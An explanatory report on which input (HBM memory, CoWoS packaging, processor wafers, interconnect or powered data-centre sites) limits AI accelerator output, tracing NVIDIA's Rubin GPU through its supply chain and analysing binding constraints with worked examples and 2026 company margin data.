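# Will memory, packaging or interconnect remain the binding constraint on AI compute?

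## How an AI accelerator is made and put to work

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, which are chip packages built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. An accelerator combines processor dies with fast memory, and it needs a server, links to other accelerators and electricity before it can do useful work. Separate industries supply these inputs and expand at their own pace, so the scarcest input limits how much new compute comes into use each year. Analysts disagree about which input is scarcest now and which will be by 2030. The candidates include memory, packaging, networking parts, processor wafers and electric power.

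One product is enough to show the whole chain: NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026.

### The processor dies

Production starts with a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds transistors and wiring on it layer by layer, using light to print the pattern of each layer. The finest layers of the newest chips need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into rectangular dies, each a separate chip.

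The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor dies for NVIDIA and most of its rivals. Its manufacturing processes are called nodes, and their names, which once referred to a physical dimension, now mostly mark a generation. N3 is the 3-nanometre class and N2 is the 2-nanometre class. N2 entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In discussions of AI chips, "leading-edge" mainly refers to wafers from these two nodes. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU uses N3P, a refinement of N3, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*.

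Each Rubin GPU contains two compute dies, which NVIDIA links so that they behave as one processor. Each die measures around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). That is close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once (the reticle limit), so a bigger processor has to be made from several dies. About 60 dies of this size fit on one wafer, and some will have defects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chip components, gives typical yields of 50 to 85 percent at advanced nodes in its *Methodology*, with lower yields for larger dies. One wafer therefore provides roughly 30 to 50 working dies, enough for 15 to 25 Rubin GPUs before any later losses.

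### The memory stacks

A processor die can hold only a little data. The rest sits in DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. In an ordinary computer, the DRAM is some distance from the processor on the circuit board, and too few wires connect them to deliver data as fast as an AI processor can use it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking DRAM dies, running copper connections through them, and placing the stack right beside the processor.

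Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the current generation, in stacks twelve dies high. Wccftech counts eight stack positions on each GPU, which implies 36 gigabytes per stack and 96 DRAM dies per GPU. NVIDIA now specifies a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, down from the 22 it described in July. Bandwidth matters because a model generating text has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly, and NVIDIA describes this phase as limited by the memory system.

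Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They use the same kind of wafers for HBM and ordinary DRAM. HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Micron figures that S&P Global (2026) reports.

Memory also shares some inputs with processors. DRAM makers use EUV machines too, and Micron had just installed one in Japan at the time of its *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Every HBM stack sits on a base die that handles the data going in and out, and TSMC lists HBM base dies among its N3 products.

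### The package and the substrate

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one unit. TSMC's main process for this is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Machines first place the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring, while it is still part of a wafer. They then cut the wafer up and mount each piece on a substrate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Rubin uses a variant named CoWoS-L, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. CoWoS-L replaces the one large sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set in a cheaper material, which allows bigger packages.

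The substrate under the interposer is a small board made of many layers of resin and copper. It connects the interposer's tightly spaced contacts to the much more widely spaced ones on a normal circuit board, and it brings in power. NVIDIA names the Taiwanese substrate makers Kinsus and Unimicron among its partners for Rubin, along with SPIL, which packages chips, and KYEC, which tests them.

A failure at this stage is expensive, because the faulty package takes its processor dies and memory with it. Epoch AI builds this into its estimate of how many wafers a given number of chips requires. For a GPU with two compute dies the formula comes to:

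processor wafers = (GPUs × 2) ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

At 60 dies per wafer and an assumed die yield of 65 percent, making a million working Rubin GPUs takes about 54,000 processor wafers if 95 percent of packages work. If only 90 percent work, it takes about 57,000 wafers and nearly half a million more HBM stacks than at 95 percent.

### Servers, racks and the network

NVIDIA mounts two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor, on a single board. A full rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and needs liquid cooling. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the racks, and companies including Dell and Supermicro sell systems built on them. NVIDIA says this supply chain includes more than 350 factories in 30 countries.

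Large models run on many accelerators, which have to exchange data constantly. The switches, cables, optical modules and lasers that link them are called the interconnect. Rubin uses two networks. Inside the rack, NVLink connects each GPU to the other 71 at 3 terabytes per second. Between racks, Ethernet or InfiniBand gives each GPU 0.45 terabytes per second, about a seventh as much. NVIDIA publishes both figures.

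Electrical signals at these speeds fade within a few metres of copper, so longer links run over optical fibre, with a module at each end that converts between electricity and laser light. NVIDIA and Broadcom are major suppliers of switch chips, and Lumentum and Coherent make lasers. A newer design moves the conversion into the switch's package. Hashrate Index describes NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch as the company's first of this kind, developed with TSMC on a process named COUPE. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that COUPE production had started by July 2026.

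### The powered building

The last stage is a data centre with cooling, backup power and an electricity supply. The cloud companies and specialist developers that build data centres depend on utilities and on the makers of transformers, turbines and cooling equipment. A data centre's size is usually given in megawatts, which can be converted into a number of chips. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, far more than the chip alone draws, because the figure also covers CPUs, networking and cooling.

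The figure of 40,000 GPUs also depends on NVIDIA's power-management software, which NVIDIA says lets an operator fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same power budget. Without any of that gain, the site might hold only 29,000. A gigawatt could therefore power roughly 290,000 to 400,000 Rubin GPUs, which would contain 2.3 to 3.2 million stacks of HBM.

### How long new capacity takes

Some stages of the chain take much longer to expand than others. In the table below, the entries for wafers, memory and packaging are based on company schedules, and those for substrates, racks and interconnect are rules of thumb.

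| Stage | Unit of capacity | Rough time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Wafers per month | Two to three years to build a fab, then one to two years to reach full output |
| HBM | DRAM wafers per month, bits or stacks | About two years to first output on an existing site, three or more to full output |
| Advanced packaging | Packaging wafers per month | Under a year in an existing building, up to three years on a new site |
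| Substrates | Panel area or units per month | About two years |
| Servers and racks | Racks per month | Months |
| Interconnect | Switch chips, optical modules, lasers | Months for module assembly, longer for chips and lasers |
| Powered buildings | Megawatts | One to three years, longer where the grid needs new lines |

Fabs take a long time to bring into production, partly because the steps must happen in sequence. A speck of dust can ruin a die, so the tools have to stand in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, very pure water and floors that damp vibration. Builders must finish the cleanroom before the first tool can go in. Engineers then install and tune hundreds of machines, run test wafers and raise the yield. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but TSMC scheduled volume production for the second half of 2027. TSMC estimates that the whole process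 takes five to seven years when it includes developing a new node.

To add capacity faster, TSMC is converting tools from its older 5-nanometre lines to N3, and it plans to close two old fabs and reuse the space. These measures help, but they are limited to the buildings and machines the company already has.

Memory follows much the same pattern. SK Hynix decided in April 2024 that it needed more cleanroom space and expected to open a new fab, M15X, by the end of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X to Open by End of 2025"*. The cleanroom opened in October 2025, and TrendForce reported plans to start making DRAM for HBM4 there in February 2026, about 22 months after the decision. SemiMedia gives 2027 as the target for full-scale production. M15X was a quick project, built next to an existing fab. Micron (2026) lists long construction lead times, too few skilled tradespeople,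 permits and energy infrastructure as causes of delay at new sites.

Companies can also open a fab in stages over several years. Argus Media's *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's plant at Yongin will have six cleanrooms. The first is due in February 2027, and investment in the other five will run to the end of 2030. A fab's opening date can therefore refer to a small part of its eventual output.

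Packaging lines can expand sooner than leading-edge fabs because the wiring on an interposer is far wider than the wiring on a processor die. A packaging line therefore needs no EUV machines, and it needs fewer process steps and a less demanding cleanroom. It also costs less. TSMC assigned 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 capital budget to advanced manufacturing processes, and 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity nearly doubled during 2025. A new leading-edge fab could not add capacity that quickly.

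The advantage shrinks when a company has no building ready. SK Hynix broke ground on an HBM packaging and testing plant in Cheongju in April 2026 and expects full operation at the end of 2027. Its packaging site in Indiana will take longer. *SK hynix breaks ground on U.S. HBM production base* (Lee, 2026) reports that construction started in August 2026 and that mass production is expected in 2029.

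Data centres can be built faster than fabs if power is available. SK Telecom's planned 2-gigawatt site in South Korea, which NVIDIA (2026) described in July, is due to bring its first section online in 2027. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that developers can sometimes arrange a large power plant sooner than the high-voltage lines to carry its output, because the lines need land and permits along their whole route.

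### From components to a working chip

Even when every factory is running, an accelerator is sold weeks or months after its parts are made. A finished processor wafer spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting. The dies then take about eight weeks to go through CoWoS, final assembly and more tests. The HBM must be on hand when packaging begins. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the processor wafer is finished about 10 weeks before the sale, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks, and that the chip enters packaging about 8 weeks before the sale. These times exclude the months the wafer spends in the fab.

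As a result, sales figures lag activity in the supply chain. Epoch AI assigns about 77 percent of the processor wafers used for chips sold in a given quarter to the previous quarter, along with two-thirds of the memory and packaging.

Getting a chip into service takes longer still. Micron began shipping HBM4 for the Rubin platform in March 2026, and by August NVIDIA could cite racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. This suggests that a new product takes about five months to go from memory shipment to working machine.

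Some chips take much longer to arrive, or never do. NVIDIA had around 700,000 finished H200 GPUs in stock at the end of 2025, many probably meant for Chinese customers once exports were approved. Earlier that year, new US export restrictions had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a GPU designed for China, and it wrote down their value. Making those chips still used wafers, memory and packaging, so Epoch AI adds them back when estimating how much of each the industry consumed.

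## What makes one input the binding constraint

Analysts call the input that limits AI compute the bottleneck, or the binding constraint. An input is binding if a little more of it would increase the amount of working AI compute, with the supply of everything else unchanged.

The simplest model assumes that every accelerator needs its inputs in fixed proportions. A Rubin GPU needs two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, and a spare die cannot replace a missing stack. Dividing the yearly supply of an input by the amount each accelerator needs gives the number of accelerators that input could support. The smallest of these numbers is the output:

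accelerators per year = min(S₁ ÷ a₁, S₂ ÷ a₂, …, Sₙ ÷ aₙ)

Here S is the supply of an input and a is the amount of it each accelerator needs. Economists call this a Leontief production function.

In an invented example, one year's supply includes enough wafers for 10 million accelerators, packaging for 9 million, powered sites for 8.5 million and HBM for 8 million. HBM limits output to 8 million, so it is the binding constraint.

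| Change in supply | Accelerators in service | Gain | Binding input afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 million | – | HBM |
| 10% more wafers, packaging and sites | 8.0 million | 0 | HBM |
| 10% more HBM | 8.5 million | 0.5 million | Powered sites |
| 10% more HBM and sites | 8.8 million | 0.8 million | HBM |
| 20% more HBM, 10% more sites | 9.0 million | 1.0 million | Packaging |

Ten percent more HBM would be enough for another 0.8 million accelerators, but the sites run out after 0.5 million.

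The shadow price of an input is the extra output gained from one more unit of it. At eight HBM stacks each, 8 million accelerators use 64 million stacks, so one more stack adds an eighth of an accelerator. One more wafer or site adds nothing. The shadow price of HBM stays at one-eighth for the next 4 million stacks and then drops to zero, so the last 2.4 million stacks of a 10 percent increase add nothing. A shadow price is therefore a poor guide to the value of a large expansion. Even doubling the HBM would add only 0.5 million accelerators, the same as the 10 percent increase.

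The model compares levels of supply. Growth rates alone can mislead, because the slowest-growing input can stay plentiful for years. A teaching calculator from Stanford treats the input with the lowest growth rate as the bottleneck. Its default annual rates are 45 percent for chip production, 35 percent for network bandwidth, 28 percent for memory bandwidth and 15 percent for energy capacity, which makes energy the bottleneck. But if sites could hold 16 million accelerators at the start and that capacity grew 15 percent a year, while HBM supply sufficed for 8 million and grew 28 percent a year, HBM would remain the tighter constraint for more than six years. Stanford presents the calculator as a toy and warns that the inputs are not really independent.

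### Scarce inputs, chokepoints and slow chips

An input can be scarce and expensive without being the binding constraint. If buyers in the example wanted 12 million accelerators, all four inputs would fall short of demand and their suppliers might be able to raise prices, but only more HBM would increase output. An input's share of a chip's cost is no better a guide, because a cheap part can hold up production as well as a costly one. Epoch AI estimates that memory already made up roughly half of component costs at the start of 2024, but identifies packaging as the main bottleneck late that year.

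A chokepoint is a stage of production controlled by so few firms or countries that they could deny it to others. Advanced-node fabrication is one, since TSMC does about 90 percent of it. However, Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of advanced processor dies in 2025, but more than 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value. Losing TSMC's wafers would have stopped most AI chip production that year, but a few more wafers would probably have increased it very little.

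Some writers also use "binding constraint" for whatever limits the speed of a single chip. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) argues that the constraint on AI infrastructure has moved from compute to memory bandwidth, and cites the 13 percent cut in Rubin's bandwidth. But each Rubin still carries as much HBM as before, so the cut doesn't change how many GPUs a given supply of HBM can fill. It reduces the work each GPU can do on tasks that memory bandwidth alone limits, where 8 million GPUs at the lower speed do the work of about 7 million at the higher one. The Stanford calculator has the same problem, because it compares growth in memory bandwidth with growth in chip production.

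Memory speed can still affect the number of chips indirectly. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that memory makers struggle to reach the speeds NVIDIA wants for HBM4 at acceptable yields. A lower speed requirement could let more stacks pass inspection.

### Hard and soft constraints

The model treats supply as fixed, but AI companies can sometimes get more of an input by outbidding its other users. A constraint is soft if they can ease it this way, and hard if it eases only when someone builds new capacity.

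Processor wafers were a soft constraint in 2025 because phone makers and other customers used most of them. AI chip designers had 12 percent of the supply, so they could have doubled their wafers by taking about a seventh of what everyone else used. They already had 90 percent of both the HBM and the packaging, so buying out every other customer would have increased their supply of either by only 11 percent.

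A soft constraint, which AI chipmakers can ease by taking supply from other buyers, becomes harder to ease as AI's share of that supply grows. Chiam and colleagues expect AI-related chips to use 86 percent of TSMC's N3 output in 2027, which would leave little to take from phone makers. AI chips made from any wafers that phone makers give up would still need memory and packaging.

HBM is harder to classify. Epoch AI treats it as a hard constraint because almost all of it already goes into AI chips. But HBM shares its wafers with ordinary DRAM, so AI companies could in principle pay memory makers to produce more HBM and less DRAM. Ordinary DRAM has become so profitable that buyers who want more HBM may have to pay enough to match that profit, according to a report that TrendForce cites.

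Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026's HBM demand, counted in bits. But HBM takes three to four times the wafer capacity per bit, on their figures, so the freed wafers would yield only about 20 to 27 percent of that demand. The dies would also have to go through stacking and testing lines, which may be full. Buyers willing to pay could therefore apparently loosen the limit on HBM wafers somewhat, but possibly not the limits on stacking and testing.

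### Inputs that tighten together

Companies plan the capacity of one input around the expected supply of another. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC sizes its CoWoS capacity with its N3 wafer limits in mind, because packaging lines without wafers would be wasted investment. This is SemiAnalysis's account, not TSMC's, but it is plausible.

If TSMC expects enough wafers for 10 million accelerators and builds packaging for exactly that many, both can run out at the same point. If memory and sites are ample, TSMC can then increase output only by expanding both, since an extra wafer would have no free packaging line to take it. Losing some of either input would still reduce output, so each one's shadow price is zero for an increase and positive for a decrease.

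Asking which of the two binds makes little sense in this situation, but one may still explain the other. Packaging lines take less time to add than fabs, so it is much easier to match packaging capacity to wafer supply than the reverse. Packaging lines may therefore be fully booked because TSMC built only enough for the wafer supply it had forecast. If that forecast was too low, for instance because phone makers gave up more wafers than TSMC expected, packaging alone could bind until TSMC added more lines.

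### Chips that need less memory

The amount of HBM each accelerator needs is not fixed either. NVIDIA planned to give Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, HBM stacks twelve dies high. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that NVIDIA began evaluating eight-high stacks as well in the third quarter of 2026, because of the expected DRAM shortage and doubts about whether twelve-high HBM4E, the next generation of HBM, would be ready in time. The Information reported that NVIDIA had tested at least three versions. By September, NVIDIA was reportedly moving toward the eight-high design (Wang, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, 2026).

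If the number of stacks per GPU stays the same, cutting each stack from twelve dies to eight reduces the need for DRAM dies by a third, so a given supply of dies is enough for 50 percent more GPUs. In the invented example, the HBM supply that was enough for 8 million accelerators would be enough for 12 million. But there are only enough sites for 8.5 million, and cutting memory per accelerator by just 6 percent would have been enough to reach that number. The full cut would increase the number of accelerators by 6 percent but reduce the total memory in service by 29 percent. Since large models need a lot of memory, this could easily be a bad trade.

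TrendForce believes that NVIDIA's main goal for Rubin Ultra is faster data transfer, with shipment volume second, so NVIDIA may not be trying to make as many chips as possible. Comparisons with the original plan should also account for a reported change in the number of dies per package. NVIDIA first announced 1 terabyte of HBM for a package with four processor dies and 16 stacks, but it has since moved to two dies per package, according to Wccftech.

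NVIDIA has already made this kind of trade with its CPU memory. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026), suppliers had not allocated NVIDIA enough for 2027, so it halved the amount on each Vera Rubin module in order to ship more modules. A more drastic option is to avoid HBM. SemiAnalysis describes a design named Rubin CPX that would replace HBM with GDDR7, a cheaper type of DRAM, and CoWoS with conventional packaging, but its memory bandwidth would be only about a tenth of a standard Rubin's.

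When one input is scarce, chip companies with enough time to redesign their products can use more of the others instead. For example, if memory is short, they can make more GPUs with less memory each, which requires more wafers, packaging and power.

### Chips made and chips switched on

The example so far puts powered sites in the same list as chip components. It is often better to separate them. Wafers, packaging and HBM limit how many accelerators factories can make, while powered sites limit how many operators can switch on:

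accelerators switched on = min(accelerators made + accelerators in storage, room at powered sites)

With 10 percent more HBM, factories in the example make 8.8 million accelerators. HBM still limits production, but operators only have sites to run 8.5 million, so they put the other 0.3 million in a warehouse.

Amazon seems to have more chips than it can power at some of its sites. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, seen by Business Insider, in which Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of NVIDIA racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion worth a month after that. Some US facilities lacked the power to run them, so Amazon stored racks in warehouses. An Amazon spokesperson called this "best business practice", and some storage is surely normal, since racks and buildings are rarely ready on the same day. Amazon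 also started taking ownership of racks earlier to secure them, which it would have little reason to do if it expected them to be easy to buy later. The stored racks are thus evidence of a current power shortage and of worry about a chip shortage.

Working compute is still expensive, even though some racks sit idle. Renting a B200, an older NVIDIA GPU, cost $6.01 an hour in October, about 40 percent above January's low, according to 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

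A powered site also depends on more than one input. *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (Semafor, 2025) reports that some finished data centres stood empty for lack of electricity, including one in California that had waited six years for a connection. Whether a site is usable also depends on the chip. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks that fit into existing telecom and shared data centres, and pitches them by arguing that new AI data centres take too long to build. A site that cannot cool a Rubin rack may be able to run one of these.

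Analysts disagree about how widespread the deployment problem is. Morgan Stanley's analysts say the industry is making more chips than it has places for, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, also on Wallstreetcn. SemiAnalysis accepts that some projects are late but thinks others have exaggerated the delays. It points out that its model predicted 1.7 gigawatts of active power for the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2026, matching the company's guidance. Both figures are forecasts, so the match doesn't show how many sites are working.

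### Over what period, for whom and for which output

Which input is the binding constraint depends on the period. Over a few months, stocks and existing factories set the limit. Over a year or two, TSMC can add packaging lines, but a memory maker that has not already started building a cleanroom will get little extra output from one in that time. Over five years, companies can expand almost everything, so an input that binds today will still bind in 2030 only if its supply keeps lagging behind the others.

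The binding constraint also depends on the buyer. Suppose the industry consists of two companies. Company A has 5 million accelerators and powered sites for 4 million, so it is limited by sites. Company B has 3 million accelerators and sites for 4.5 million, so it is limited by accelerators. Chips appear to bind across the industry, which has 8 million accelerators and room for 8.5 million, but a million of A's accelerators sit idle. All 8 million would run if A could install its surplus at B's sites.

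This may be why executives and analysts can seem to contradict each other. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. A few months later, Chiam and colleagues wrote that a lack of silicon was stopping the largest cloud companies from deploying more compute. Both could be right, because Nadella was talking about one company, Chiam and colleagues were writing about the industry, and the two statements describe different months.

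Finally, the binding constraint can depend on whether output means chips made, chips switched on or computing work done. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, suggests that operators replace older chips in existing data centres with newer, more efficient ones, according to 卜. This would increase the computing work done without adding sites. For an operator that can do this, the supply of new chips, and so perhaps HBM, can bind even when all its buildings are full.

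## What prices and profit margins reveal about the bottleneck

Memory makers earned record profits in 2026. For the third quarter, SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80 percent. It is tempting to conclude that memory must be the bottleneck on AI compute. The argument goes like this:

1. When an input is scarce, buyers bid up its price.
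2. A higher price raises the supplier's profit margin.
3. So the supplier with the highest margin, or the fastest-rising one, makes the binding input.

Memory probably was the scarcest chip component for much of 2026, but the margins are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

### Margins along the supply chain

In their latest quarterly results, the memory makers reported margins well above TSMC's. In the table, gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the products. Operating margin also subtracts the cost of research, sales and administration.

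| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | June–August | 87.0% | 80.7% |
| SK Hynix | July–September | – | 80% |
| Samsung, all chips | July–September | – | 72% |
| TSMC | July–September | 66.4% | 58.7% |

Samsung's chip business earned 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). Memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of that revenue (박, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, 2026). Samsung's memory margin was about 76 percent if its other chips broke even, and higher if they lost money.

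Memory margins have also risen rapidly. A year earlier, SK hynix had an operating margin of 47 percent. Micron's was 32 percent, according to 박 (2026) in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. TSMC's gross margin, by contrast, fell 1.3 percentage points from the second quarter to the third, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

Higher prices explain most of the rise in memory revenue. SK Hynix shipped about 10 percent more DRAM in the third quarter than in the second, while its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Part of the price increase came from selling more HBM4, which costs more than older memory. Samsung's average memory price for January to September was about 3.7 times its 2025 average, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026).

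Market power alone can't explain the rise in margins. Samsung ran its memory lines at 100 percent of available hours over those nine months, which suggests it wasn't holding back output to raise prices. The three companies that dominate the memory market also dominated it a year earlier, when margins were far lower. They may, however, have been slow to build new fabs.

Once a margin is this high, it says little about further changes in scarcity. For a product that costs c to make and sells for p:

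gross margin = 1 − c ÷ p

Micron's gross margin rose from 45.7 to 87.0 percent in a year, so its production costs fell from 54 to 13 cents per dollar of sales. Its prices therefore rose about 4.2-fold relative to its costs. If prices doubled again and costs stayed the same, the margin would rise by only 6.5 points. Micron forecasts a slightly lower margin next quarter, about 86 percent, although it expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

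Higher spending on HBM does not by itself show that memory is the bottleneck, because spending also rises when each chip uses more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, and memory's share of component costs reached about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes the shift to the growing amount of memory in each chip. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, while the older H200 has 141, so the HBM cost per GPU would have doubled at a constant price per gigabyte, even if HBM were plentiful.

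### When ordinary DRAM pays better than HBM

The product with the highest profit margin isn't necessarily the one limiting AI compute. Micron's mobile and client unit, which sells memory for phones and laptops, had the highest gross margin of the company's four units in the June–August quarter, at 90 percent, 龙 reports. The cloud memory unit, which includes Micron's HBM, had the lowest, at 83 percent. The mobile and client unit was also the only one to ship less memory than before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, yet its revenue grew by 14 percent in the quarter.

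Comparing companies gives a similar result. SK Hynix had half of all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026). The two companies nevertheless had about the same operating margin.

The main reason is contract timing. Memory makers and their customers usually set HBM prices a year in advance, but they renegotiate most ordinary DRAM prices at least every quarter. Hart reports that TrendForce forecast a 58 to 63 percent rise in contract prices for ordinary DRAM in the second quarter of 2026. HBM buyers had already locked in most of their prices for the year. By March, Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed those on contracted HBM.

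The change looks starker per wafer. According to Hart, TrendForce expected HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, to go from four or five times the price of server DRAM to only one or two times by the end of 2026. HBM also needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, a figure known as the wafer trade ratio. If TrendForce's figures are prices per bit, then:

HBM revenue per wafer ÷ DRAM revenue per wafer = price ratio ÷ wafer trade ratio

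At the old prices, a wafer of HBM3E brought in 1.3 to 1.7 times as much revenue as a wafer of server DRAM. At the new prices, it brings in only 0.3 to 0.7 times as much, and the memory maker still has to pay for stacking and extra testing.

Memory makers kept expanding HBM even though moving wafers out of it would have raised that year's profit, perhaps because they had signed contracts and wanted NVIDIA's future business. But they had little reason to make more than they had promised. The old contract prices may therefore have prolonged the HBM shortage as well as hidden it.

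The high price and margins of ordinary DRAM suggest that wafers are scarce, though stacking lines could be short too. If only the stacking lines were full, memory makers would have wafers to spare for ordinary DRAM, and its price should fall.

HBM makers had a chance to catch up on prices in negotiations for 2027. Hart, citing the Korea Economic Daily, reports that the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack would rise 121 percent, from about $600 in 2026 to about $1,300 in 2027. Statements from SK Hynix and Micron are consistent with a large increase but don't confirm the dollar figures. SK Hynix told analysts that it had fixed HBM prices and volumes for 2027 with its main customers, 董 reports. Micron has contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, according to 박. Both companies expect the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow, but neither predicts that it will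 close, so HBM may remain less profitable even at roughly double the price.

With eight stacks per GPU, the reported price increase would add $5,600 to the cost of a Rubin, or $1.6 to $2.2 billion to the cost of a gigawatt of them. But a B200 rented out at October's rate of $6.01 an hour brings in $5,600 in 39 days, before electricity and other costs. A buyer with everything except HBM could afford to pay far more than $1,300 for a stack. SK Hynix also says customers want more than twice what it can supply, which suggests the price hasn't risen enough to balance supply and demand.

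### Rationing at TSMC and pricing power at NVIDIA

TSMC's lower margin is poor evidence that processor wafers are easy to get. Chiam and colleagues expected the company to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. They say TSMC chooses which customers get wafers and puts AI chips ahead of consumer electronics. If it sold to the highest bidder instead, its prices might be much higher. At its current costs, TSMC would have to charge about 2.6 times as much to match Micron's gross margin. It may be keeping prices down so that customers don't move to Intel or Samsung.

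TSMC's expansion also lowers its margin. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the third-quarter fall in gross margin to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips, which are less profitable while production ramps up. According to 张, TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin over the next few years, compared with nearly 2 in 2026. A shortage can therefore lower a supplier's margin for a while if the supplier responds by building expensive new capacity.

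A company can also earn a high margin without controlling the bottleneck. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 75 percent for its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in January 2025, while TSMC's was about 56 percent in 2024. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024, and TSMC did most of that packaging. An analyst who looked for the highest margin would have picked NVIDIA, which has no packaging lines. NVIDIA could charge so much because customers had few good alternatives to its chips and software, and it would probably have kept much of that pricing power even if packaging had been plentiful.

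The shortage may still have added to NVIDIA's profit. When packaging is the only missing input, one more package allows one more accelerator to be built, and the companies involved bargain over the extra profit. A company with a strong bargaining position can take much of that profit without making the scarce part. TSMC's company-wide margin was an especially poor gauge of the packaging shortage because packaging brought in only a small part of its revenue.

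### Gauges that react sooner

Even when high margins correctly identify the bottleneck, they appear late. Epoch AI estimates that the share of HBM going to the four large chip designers jumped in the first quarter of 2025, but Micron's operating margin was still only 32 percent that summer. Margins may respond even more slowly in the future, because SK Hynix has sold over half its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements that set a price range.

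Spot prices for ordinary DRAM, which traders set for immediate delivery, can change daily. If they fall below contract prices, buyers have good reason to resist the next contract increase. HBM has no comparable spot market because memory makers produce it for particular customers, who must first test and approve it. DRAM spot prices can reflect tight supply of the wafers that HBM shares with other memory, but they also move with demand for phones and PCs.

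Lead times, the waits between order and delivery, get longer as soon as a supplier's queue grows. But they can overstate demand, because a customer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to ask for double. SK Hynix's statement that demand is more than twice its supply may be inflated for the same reason.

Prepayments are harder to exaggerate. At the start of September 2026, Micron's long-term liabilities under customer contracts stood at $12.9 billion, up from $0.6 billion a quarter earlier, 龙 reports. This item normally consists of money customers have paid for goods due more than a year later. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, according to Epoch AI. Such offers are good evidence of what buyers expect to be scarce, but the buyers may be wrong.

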